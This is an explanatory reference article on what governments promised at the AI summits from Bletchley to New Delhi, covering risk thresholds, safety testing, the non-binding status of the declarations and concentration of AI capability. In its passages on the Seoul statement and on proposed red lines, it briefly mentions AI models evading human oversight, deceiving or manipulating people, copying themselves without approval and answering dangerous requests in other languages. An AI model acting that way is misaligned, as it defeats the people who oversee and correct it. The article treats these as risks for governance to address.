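# AI summit declarations: what governments have promised on shared safety frameworks and on the concentration of AI capability

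## The AI summits and the documents they produced

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Heads of government, ministers, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. At every summit so far, governments have endorsed a summit declaration, which sets out shared views and intentions but is not a treaty. Its commitments are non-binding political promises, so a government that breaks one does not breach international law. Before the 2025 Paris summit, the European Commission told member states that any statement from the meeting would be a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial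 Intelligence* (2025).

### Why governments began to meet in 2023

British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced the first summit in June 2023. SiliconANGLE reported in *UK announces global summit to discuss safety measures for AI* (2023) that some experts were comparing the danger from AI to that of pandemics or nuclear weapons. According to the UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, countries, technology companies and researchers were to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks.

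Sunak argued for acting quickly because AI was developing fast, which he attributed to better chips and more computing power. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) adds two reasons from the discussions. Participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year, and they thought that governments had only a fragmented understanding of the technology. These reasons don't explain why countries should cooperate rather than each regulate its own companies. The governments called for cooperation because they considered many of the risks international by nature, according to the UK government's copy of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

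The British hosts limited the agenda to two risks, described in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*. One was misuse, for example when AI helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system does not follow human values and intentions. Participants disagreed about these priorities, and many wanted governments to deal with bias, disinformation and crime at the same time.

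Later hosts widened the summits' scope. France added the future of work, culture and AI in the public interest, and India organised its summit around seven themes, including skills and energy efficiency. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "frontier" or "safety".

| Date | Host and name | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
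| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park), AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration; chair's statement on safety testing; chair's summary |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair, AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris), AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement) |
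| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi), AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (companies) |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | None yet |
| 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | None yet |

The New Delhi declaration appears under several dates, but all refer to the same document. The summit ran from 16 to 20 February, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The embassy's copy has 18–19 February in its heading, and News On AIR reported the adoption on 21 February in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). In New Delhi, the Swiss president announced the Geneva summit and named the Emirates as host of the one after it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*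 (2026). The Geneva dates come from NDTV (2026).

### Four kinds of document

A summit usually leaves several papers behind, and the main difference between them is who stands behind the words.

A leaders' declaration is a text that heads of state or government endorse, as the leaders of ten countries and the European Union did in Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is short and general, with nine paragraphs and an annex in the Australian government's copy. The Bletchley Declaration has much the same standing, although the countries attending agreed to it on 1 November, a day before the leaders' session.

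A ministerial statement, issued in the names of ministers, ranks below a leaders' declaration but can contain more. In Seoul, a larger group of ministers met the day after the leaders and discussed matters that the leaders' Seoul Declaration does not mention. They described abilities that could make a model a severe risk, such as giving real help to someone who wants a chemical or biological weapon, or evading human oversight. They also planned to work on severe-risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards.

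A chair's summary is the host's own account of the discussion, and other governments do not have to accept its wording. The British summary of the Bletchley summit mixes what participants agreed, what some of them proposed, and what the UK itself wanted. For instance, it records the view of "multiple participants" that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, but no government promised to act on that view.

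A host can also make an agreement sound firmer than it was. According to the British summary, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the separate chair's statement on that session, uses weaker wording. It records that participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together on testing, and that governments planned to invest in testing capability "depending on their circumstances". The statement on testing is a better source than the summary for what participants accepted at that session.

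The same statement recorded the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Other countries have set up similar bodies, some under different names.

A company pledge is a promise by companies, even when a government announces it. The leaders in Seoul "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so they took on no duty to carry them out or to make sure that companies did. The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, and AI companies endorsed them. One of the two commitments is to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use the companies' systems, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Such a pledge does not by itself bring verification, which is a check by someone other than the company that the commitment has been kept.

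Some documents do not fit these four kinds. The New Delhi declaration has side documents, including a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the endorsing governments "take note of" as voluntary and non-binding. A government can therefore endorse the declaration without joining the charter. In November 2026, heads of government and company chief executives signed the same text in Paris, so some of its promises are from governments, some from companies and some from both.

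### What "frontier AI" means

The Bletchley Declaration defined the "frontier" of AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also included narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, if they reached that level of capability and could cause harm.

The word "match" means that the Bletchley wording covers the best models of the day. In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had confined the term "frontier model" to models that *exceed* the most advanced existing ones, which no model then on the market could do. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation,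 as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The Bletchley wording answers only his objection about existing models.

The definition of frontier AI still leaves unclear what "today" means. If it means November 2023, many ordinary models of 2026 are frontier AI. If it means the present day, a model leaves the category as soon as better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before. The second reading is more natural for governments worried about what comes next, but they have not settled the question, and the Seoul texts and the November 2026 text all use the term without defining it.

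### Two senses of "safety framework"

A shared safety framework is a set of rules, risk thresholds or test methods that several governments agree to use in common. A company safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks. A company can rewrite its policy at any time unless a law prevents it, but changing a shared framework requires the consent of the governments that agreed to it.

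Seven AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, published safety policies on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. Governments had no comparable shared policy. In the Bletchley Declaration, they referred to "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that national approaches might differ. The governments at the session on testing planned to develop shared standards only "in due course".

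The Seoul Ministerial Statement uses "frameworks" in yet another sense, to mean rules that each government would set up in its own jurisdiction. By November 2026 the signatories in Paris were committing to "a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". They did not specify whether the existing frameworks were government rules, company policies or both. It helps to check who would write any framework mentioned in a declaration and who could change it.

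### Three kinds of concentration

Capability concentration occurs when only a few companies, countries or people hold the most capable AI and the means to build it. Those means include compute, which means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. The term covers three situations that need different remedies.

Market concentration is the narrower case in which a few firms dominate a market. If three companies sold nearly all the computing services that AI developers rent, for example, they could raise prices or refuse to serve a rival, and a competition authority could intervene.

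AI capability may be concentrated in a few countries. Participants at Bletchley raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. The guest list for the session on testing roughly illustrates the imbalance. Nine of the ten companies on it were American or had an American parent, and the tenth, Mistral AI, was French. But it is only a guest list, and it included no Chinese developers, so it cannot measure who could build what.

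A few people, such as a chief executive or a president, may control a model far better than anything available to anyone else and need nobody's consent to use it. Competition law offers little protection here, because the model need never go on sale. The Seoul ministers' promise on national rules does not cover this case either, because it applies only to "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, not to systems that a company or ministry keeps for its own use.

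A promise to "democratise" AI, or to widen access to it, may reduce one of the three kinds of concentration and leave the others unchanged. Five fierce competitors in one country would make for a healthy market but leave every other country dependent on that one. A government that built a powerful public model could reduce private firms' control of the technology while putting it in the hands of a few officials.

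### Two different Paris documents

The Paris Statement came out of the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The Paris Declaration, on AI safety and security, dates from November 2026 and does not belong to the numbered series of summits. The two have different signatories and subjects, but "the Paris declaration on AI" could mean either.

The later text also goes by three titles. The Dutch version is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French presidency published the same text a day earlier, on 9 November, as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Canada combined the two names in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The opening of the 2025 Statement also refers to the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, an earlier initiative on development finance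 rather than AI. The date is the safest way to tell these texts apart.

### The limit to civil uses

The Paris Statement, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), opens with a note that it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only". The statement presents this as the approach of the earlier summits. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain such a sentence, so the note made an existing practice explicit. According to the British chair's summary, military use was not the main subject on either day at Bletchley, and the UK and other countries pointed instead to a separate series of meetings on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had begun in February 2023.

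The civil-only limit narrows the Paris Statement considerably. The statement does not apply to an army's targeting software, or to a government that concentrates the most capable AI in its armed forces. The limit is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because one model can serve both a hospital and a defence ministry, and a model still in training has no "use" to classify. National security risks are distinct from military use. A civil model that helps a terrorist poses such a risk, and the governments at the Bletchley session on testing wanted tests for these risks. The New Delhi declaration and the November 2026 text have no civil-only note, but neither contains a promise about military AI.

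## How to tell what a declaration commits a government to

Summit declarations contain both promises and opinions, and official summaries often fail to distinguish them. After Bletchley, the British government told MPs in a statement on the UK Parliament website that the declaration had "committed countries to further collaborate" on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. In the declaration itself, the countries wrote only that their "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk will focus on" such matters, and a government can keep to an agenda by attending meetings.

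Five questions help to separate a promise from an opinion. The test is a reading aid made for this reference. It has no legal standing, and no government or court uses it. A clause gets one point for each question that it answers:

1. Who must act? The clause has to give a task to identifiable governments.
2. How strong is the verb? Governments have to announce an action of their own, with a verb such as "will", "resolve to" or "plan to". Verbs such as "recognise", "note" and "welcome" express a view and get nothing.
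3. What exactly must they do? An outsider should be able to tell whether the result exists.
4. By when? A date or an event, such as the next summit, is enough.
5. Who checks? Someone other than the governments making the promise must have the job of reporting on it.

### Five clauses and their scores

| Clause | Who | Verb | What | When | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: "resolve to support" a research network | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
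| Seoul: "recognize our role" in setting up risk frameworks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seoul: "plan" to develop threshold proposals before the Paris summit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Paris Statement: "avoiding market concentration" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi: "take note of" a voluntary charter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the UK government's copy of the Bletchley declaration, the countries resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The list of countries at the end shows who made the promise, and "resolve" announces an action, but "support" could mean money, staff or only a statement of approval. The network also "encompasses and complements existing and new" collaboration, so research already under way would count towards it.

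Both Seoul clauses come from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In one clause, ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. The clause gives the task to governments, which counts in its favour. But recognising a role does not commit ministers to performing it, and a "framework" could be anything from a criminal statute to non-binding advice.

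The other Seoul clause is much more exact. Ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify severe-risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" for consideration before the Paris summit. From February 2025 anyone could ask to see the proposals, and the Paris Statement did not mention thresholds. A strict reader might deduct two of the clause's four points, because "plan" is weaker than "will" and "ambition" makes the deadline a goal rather than a commitment. The clause would then score the same as Bletchley's.

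In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants "affirmed" a list of priorities, and "avoiding market concentration" is half of one item on it. Dozens of governments signed the statement, as did the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The clause on market concentration does not assign any of them a task, name a market, or specify what level of concentration would be too high.

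The New Delhi clause also commits governments to nothing. In the final text of the AI Impact Summit (2026), governments "take note of" the charter on the diffusion of AI. They are the subject of the sentence, but their only action is to take note, which they complete by endorsing the text. The phrase comes from United Nations drafting, where the General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

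A clause with a strong verb can still commit a government to little. The ministers in Seoul also declared themselves "committed to promoting AI education", which any government that teaches computing in schools can claim to be doing. Small qualifiers can weaken a promise just as much. The same ministers planned to share the datasets their institutes use to test models, but only "as appropriate", so each government can decide not to share them.

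None of the five clauses gets the point for checking. The Seoul ministers could have earned all five points by writing, for example, that each government would publish by 31 January 2025 the level of capability at which it considers a model too dangerous to release, and that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would report which governments had done so. Precision alone would not have made that commitment legally binding.

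### Why the declarations are not treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". A document titled "declaration" could therefore be a treaty. The European Union and several international organisations have also endorsed summit declarations. A declaration they have endorsed could still be a treaty, because a 1986 United Nations convention applies a similar definition to agreements between states and international organisations.

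The summit declarations are written agreements, mostly between states, that are not intended to create legal obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to tell whether an agreement is intended to do so. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the first five conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee. They define a non-binding agreement as a written one that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" and has no other binding effect under international law.

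The committee looks first at the text. If the participants have written that their agreement is not legally binding, that is "normally sufficient" to show what they intended, though another provision, such as one on settling disputes, might contradict it. If the text contains no such sentence, the reader has to weigh all the evidence together, including the circumstances in which the participants adopted the agreement and what they did afterwards. The committee pointed to Somalia v. Kenya, in which the International Court of Justice held that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty. These conclusions are provisional, and the commission has left the detailed list of indicators to a later session.

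None of the four texts in the table states that the declaration itself is non-binding. In the New Delhi text, the words "voluntary and non-binding" describe the charter and other side documents. The evidence that the declarations are not treaties is therefore indirect, but there is plenty of it. None of them uses the word "shall", which treaties usually use to impose duties, and none has provisions on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. The Paris signatories include companies and charities, which cannot be parties to a treaty under either Vienna convention.

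The conduct of at least one endorser also suggests that the New Delhi declaration is non-binding. The agenda entry for the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), which concerned that declaration, reads "Approval of a non-binding instrument". One endorser's classification does not prove what the others intended, but nothing in the declaration's text suggests that they saw it differently.

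A non-binding text can still matter in law. Some members of the drafting committee noted that such agreements can help interpret a treaty, and Fife added that they may bind a participant under its own domestic law. A declaration can also repeat existing duties. In Seoul, ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Those treaties already bind their parties, so this part of the declaration adds no new legal duty.

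### Why governments choose non-binding texts

*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), by the American political scientist Charles Lipson, gives four reasons governments choose informal agreements: they can avoid a formal and visible pledge, skip ratification, change the terms when circumstances change, and reach agreement quickly. All four apply to AI. At Bletchley the countries referred to the "rapid and uncertain rate of change", which is a reason to avoid rules that are hard to amend. An American president who wanted a treaty would normally need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it.

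*Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) collects governments' views for the International Law Commission. Some governments regarded flexibility and informality as the core value of such agreements, and many wanted the commission to avoid restricting them.

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described international law as harder or softer in three respects. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those who accept it, precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, and delegation is how much authority the parties give to someone else to interpret and apply the rule. Soft law is weaker in at least one of the three. Under soft law, governments give up less sovereignty, can compromise more easily, and can learn about a problem before they commit themselves more firmly.

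The three can vary separately, so a government that refuses any legal obligation can still accept a precise task, a date and an outside checker. The non-binding form of AI declarations explains why they create no legal duties, but not why most of the clauses in the table have no deadline and none has an outside checker.

One explanation for the vagueness, given in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (Sharma, 2026), is that including many governments usually means diluting the language. Israel and Iran both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Russia and Ukraine. The United States also endorsed it, although its delegate Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The text relied on voluntary initiatives, so he had little to object to.

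The number of signatories cannot be the whole explanation, because in Seoul the same 27 countries and the EU agreed to a four-point clause and a one-point clause in the same document. The subject of each clause probably made the difference. Developing proposals takes a ministry some staff time, while a firm promise to set up national rules would have made ministers answerable to their own parliaments for keeping it.

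A non-binding text suits a government that is unsure what to do about a new technology. It equally suits one that wants credit for acting but has no plan to act, and the wording will often be identical in both cases.

### What the drafts reveal

Comparing a draft with the final text can show where a promise became weaker, for example if "will" became "may" or a date disappeared. Late drafts are public for two of the AI summits, and both are almost the same as the final texts.

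Every "take note of" and "voluntary" in the final New Delhi declaration was already in the draft of 10 February 2026, which appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). After that draft, the editors corrected some grammar and spelling, removed a placeholder for the number of countries and added the list of endorsers. A copy that the Council sent to delegations on 13 February had the same substance and still had the earlier mistakes.

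India did not publish the declaration when the summit ended. On 20 February its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, declined to give details of the text. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported him saying that more than 70 signatories had joined and that he hoped to pass 80. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn counted 86 countries when the text came out a day later, and the list now has 90, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The delay brought in more signatories but did not substantively change the wording.

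This complicates Sharma's argument about the large tent. The last twenty or so endorsers cannot have diluted the declaration, because it was already weak when they joined. The host may have written it loosely from the start to attract them, or other governments may have weakened it earlier. The February draft does not show which, since its cover note already calls it "revised".

The Paris Statement has a similar history. *Leaked*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reproduced a draft of 30 January 2025 in full during the week before the summit. The statement the French presidency issued on 11 February differs from that draft in its count of participating countries, its paragraph numbers, its list of signatories and three footnotes. One footnote sets the limit to civil uses. Another lists nine founding members of a new platform for AI in the public interest, including France, Kenya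 and India. The draft had mentioned only "founding members", so the footnote shows who was responsible. The third only refers to an earlier UN summit on the information society.

The leaked draft already contained nothing on severe-risk thresholds, so the French hosts did not drop them in a last-minute bargain at the summit. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Others complained that it ignored the promises from Bletchley and Seoul. The hosts had several days to respond but did not change the paragraph on safety.

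### Can weak wording still change what governments do?

A serious objection to scoring declarations this way is that a text with no legal force can still change how governments act, because people at home and abroad hold them to what they signed. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on principles for borders, cooperation and human rights. The signatories stated that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

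Soviet leaders accepted the human rights passages in the Helsinki Final Act to gain recognition of Europe's post-war borders. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to document Soviet violations of those passages, and in 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents behind Charter 77 also appealed to the Act. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that this pressure from dissidents contributed to the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe.

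It is hard to know how much the Final Act helped weaken the communist governments. The Soviet authorities imprisoned Orlov, and his group disbanded in 1982. Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also weakened those governments.

Even if Thomas is right, Helsinki is a poor defence of vague language. The signatories of the Final Act made fairly specific promises, such as to consider favourably people's applications to visit relatives abroad. They also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried out the Act. It would therefore do better on the five questions than most AI clauses. The example supports the claim that a non-binding text can influence governments, but gives little support to the idea that a vague one can.

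The AI summits offer a small but more direct test. On 2 November 2023 the countries at Bletchley "agreed to support the development" of an independent scientific report on AI risks, according to the chair's statement (UK government, 2023). "Support" is the same loose verb as in the clause on the research network. But an interim report was out by the following May, when ministers at the AI Seoul Summit noted its publication. This was probably less because of the wording than because Britain commissioned the report and provided its staff. The threshold plan had a better clause, but no government had taken on the work in the same way.

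So a high score is a poor guide to whether a government will deliver, though it does indicate that a failure would be easier to show. Before the Paris summit, Transformer could quote the ministers' words about thresholds, including the deadline, and compare them with a draft that left thresholds out. Nobody could do that with "avoiding market concentration", because no state of the market would count as breaking it.

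## What governments promised on risk thresholds and safety testing

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but not on how capable a model would have to be before it was too dangerous to release without further safeguards. In Seoul six months later, ministers planned to develop proposals on this. Governments left the question out of the declarations from the next two summits.

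### Bletchley: a shared concern and separate policies

The Bletchley Declaration says the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In response, each would build its own risk-based policies and collaborate with the others "as appropriate".

These policies were to include tools for safety testing and ways to measure what models can do, but the countries did not choose a common test or a pass mark. Two countries could therefore test the same model, disagree about whether it was safe to release, and both keep to the declaration. The countries said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of unusually powerful systems, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

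### What the ministers planned in Seoul

The Seoul Ministerial Statement went further on safety than any other text from the four summits. It gave two examples of abilities that could make a frontier model a severe risk. One was the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. "Meaningfully" is difficult to apply because a chemistry textbook also helps someone who wants to make a nerve agent, so a tester has to know how much extra help from a model would count. The example does not cover help to a government's own weapons programme, although the weapons treaties that the ministers cited in the same paragraph bind states.

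The other example was a model evading human oversight, such as by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. Here the ministers included a model's "propensity" as well as its capability. Testers need different experiments to measure the two, because a model may be able to deceive its operators but rarely do so.

Neither example mentions cyberattacks, even though the Bletchley countries had been as worried about cybersecurity as about biotechnology. The ministers didn't present their examples as a complete list, so they could have added cyberattacks later.

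The ministers recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", which are tests by someone other than the developer. This is weaker than a commitment to require such tests. The clause covers only models developed in a government's own jurisdiction, so a country that imports all its frontier AI recognised no role in having it tested.

The ministers also planned for their AI safety institutes to work together on testing guidelines. They aimed for "interoperability", which should make it easier for one institute to use another's results. They wanted testing methods to account for different languages and cultures. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language.

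The ministers wanted to identify the threshold at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Mitigations are safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or limits on who can use the model. Under this plan, a developer could still release a model that crossed the threshold if its safeguards were good enough.

Some accounts overstated the plan. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the summit, described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers planned to work on thresholds together but did not promise to adopt a common one. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, overstated the plan further. A red line usually means a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and the ministers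 had planned nothing of that kind.

The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The day before, sixteen companies had signed a pledge to set their own thresholds. If governments did not set theirs, each company would decide for itself what counted as severe.

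### What came of the plan before the Paris summit

The ministers did not name anyone to write the proposals. The most visible work came from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which opened in July 2024, cited several reasons for the exercise, including the Seoul summit and rules in Europe and the United States that already used thresholds. The OECD launched the consultation on behalf of the co-chairs of one of its expert groups, and 45 people took part.

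The OECD also surveyed experts that autumn, together with researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (an average score of 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14). They firmly rejected letting companies alone set them (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks (1.08).

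These answers concern how to set a threshold and what qualities it should have, but none gives a level. The paper concludes that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Support for thresholds may also be overstated, because the survey never directly asked whether they were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they were. Almost half of the experts who gave their location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

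On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session near Paris on risk thresholds. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), refers to the ambition in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It lists speakers from the EU's AI Office, the British institute, Google DeepMind, Meta and the OECD's nuclear agency, but no ministers. A summary of the discussions, OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus, and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

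Officials and safety institute staff did discuss thresholds before the deadline, as the ministers had hoped. The survey is probably the closest public equivalent to the promised proposals, but it does not propose a threshold, and no government endorsed it as policy. The full paper came out in August 2025, six months after the summit. Governments may have exchanged drafts in private, but if they did, the Paris Statement included nothing from them.

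### Why a common threshold is hard to set

Governments first have to choose among three main types of threshold. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

Two hypothetical models show how far the three can diverge. One is a general assistant trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The other is a smaller model trained mostly on biology with 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

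Compute is the easiest of the three to apply. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, imposed requirements above 10²⁶. The general assistant is above the European threshold but below the American one, so the two governments would have treated it differently. The biology model is below both.

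To measure capability, testers could give a laboratory planning task to people without scientific training. Suppose 10% succeed without help, 15% with the general assistant and 40% with the biology model. If "meaningful" assistance means at least doubling the success rate, only the biology model crosses the threshold. If it means any clear improvement, both do. Testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model needs more scrutiny, depending on whether they measure compute or capability.

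A risk threshold would come closest to what governments care about, but applying one requires knowing how many people will attempt an attack, and nobody knows that. Suppose that someone who attempts a biological attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the biology model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it. If 20 people a year make an attempt, the model raises the annual chance of at least one successful attack from about 0.2% to about 2%. If only two people try, it raises the chance from about 0.02% to about 0.2%. A government that accepts a chance of up to 1% a year would demand more safeguards in the first case but not in the second, even though the model is the same.

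Aviation regulators can use risk thresholds because they have better data than exists for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. Participants in the Paris session pointed out that frontier models are new, change constantly and have little history of accidents. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to list all the ways they could cause harm. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

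The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues had doubts about all three measures. They agreed that there was no reliable way to estimate risk (1.23) and that the weaknesses of existing tests made capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). They disagreed about compute more than any other subject. Its supporters in the public consultation liked that it is simple to count before a model is released. Critics replied that it is a poor guide to danger and that more efficient training methods soon make any limit out of date. The experts broadly agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a model is unacceptably risky (1.20).

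Commercial interests add to the disagreement. Private-sector respondents were slightly against using compute to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents were in favour (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also less keen on requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Countries can reasonably differ on how much danger to accept in return for a model's benefits, because this is a value judgement that even perfect measurements would not settle. A country with a large AI industry has more to lose from a strict limit than one without, but both would suffer from an epidemic that a model had helped to start.

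These difficulties explain why governments could not agree on an exact number within nine months. They are a weaker excuse for publishing no joint proposal, because governments can describe a capability threshold in words first and make it more precise later. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines in words. One was that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Another was that none should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

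Developers had also converged on which dangers to measure. Participants in the Paris session noted that company safety frameworks often set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity, and for models acting autonomously. Two of these areas overlap with the ministers' examples from Seoul. Governments could have started from these areas and published a first version of the thresholds that stated its uncertainties.

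### Voluntary measures in Paris and New Delhi

In the three-sentence safety paragraph of the Paris Statement, participants at the AI Action Summit praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not specify which ones, so it is unclear whether they meant the ministers' threshold plan or only the company pledges. Their own promises in that paragraph were to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, such as disinformation, and to continue work on AI transparency. Both are worthwhile, but neither would help anyone decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

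Elsewhere in the Paris text, participants listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among their priorities and saw a need for "global reflection" on safety and several other subjects. They did not set an end date for that reflection or name a body to carry it out.

In New Delhi a year later, governments at the AI Impact Summit recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The reference to policy frameworks leaves room for regulation. But the governments did not mention outside evaluation, which the Seoul ministers had wanted to promote, and industry was the only group they named to lead any of the measures. Of the 98 statements in the OECD survey, experts most strongly rejected the one that companies alone should set thresholds.

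The change from "safety" to "security" may also narrow the subject. "Security" easily covers a criminal who misuses a model or a hacker who steals it, but less clearly covers a model that evades its operators' control, the second of the ministers' examples in Seoul.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The one new safety project in the New Delhi declaration is the Trusted AI Commons. Governments recognised it as a "voluntary and non-binding" platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) and best practices that anyone can use and adapt. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the organisers' list of results, includes a framework for the Commons and a guidance note on AI governance. The note is probably the "voluntary guidance note" that the declaration mentions alongside the Commons.

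*India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research, an Indian think tank, describes the Commons as an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. It also offers guides to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and contributors take part voluntarily.

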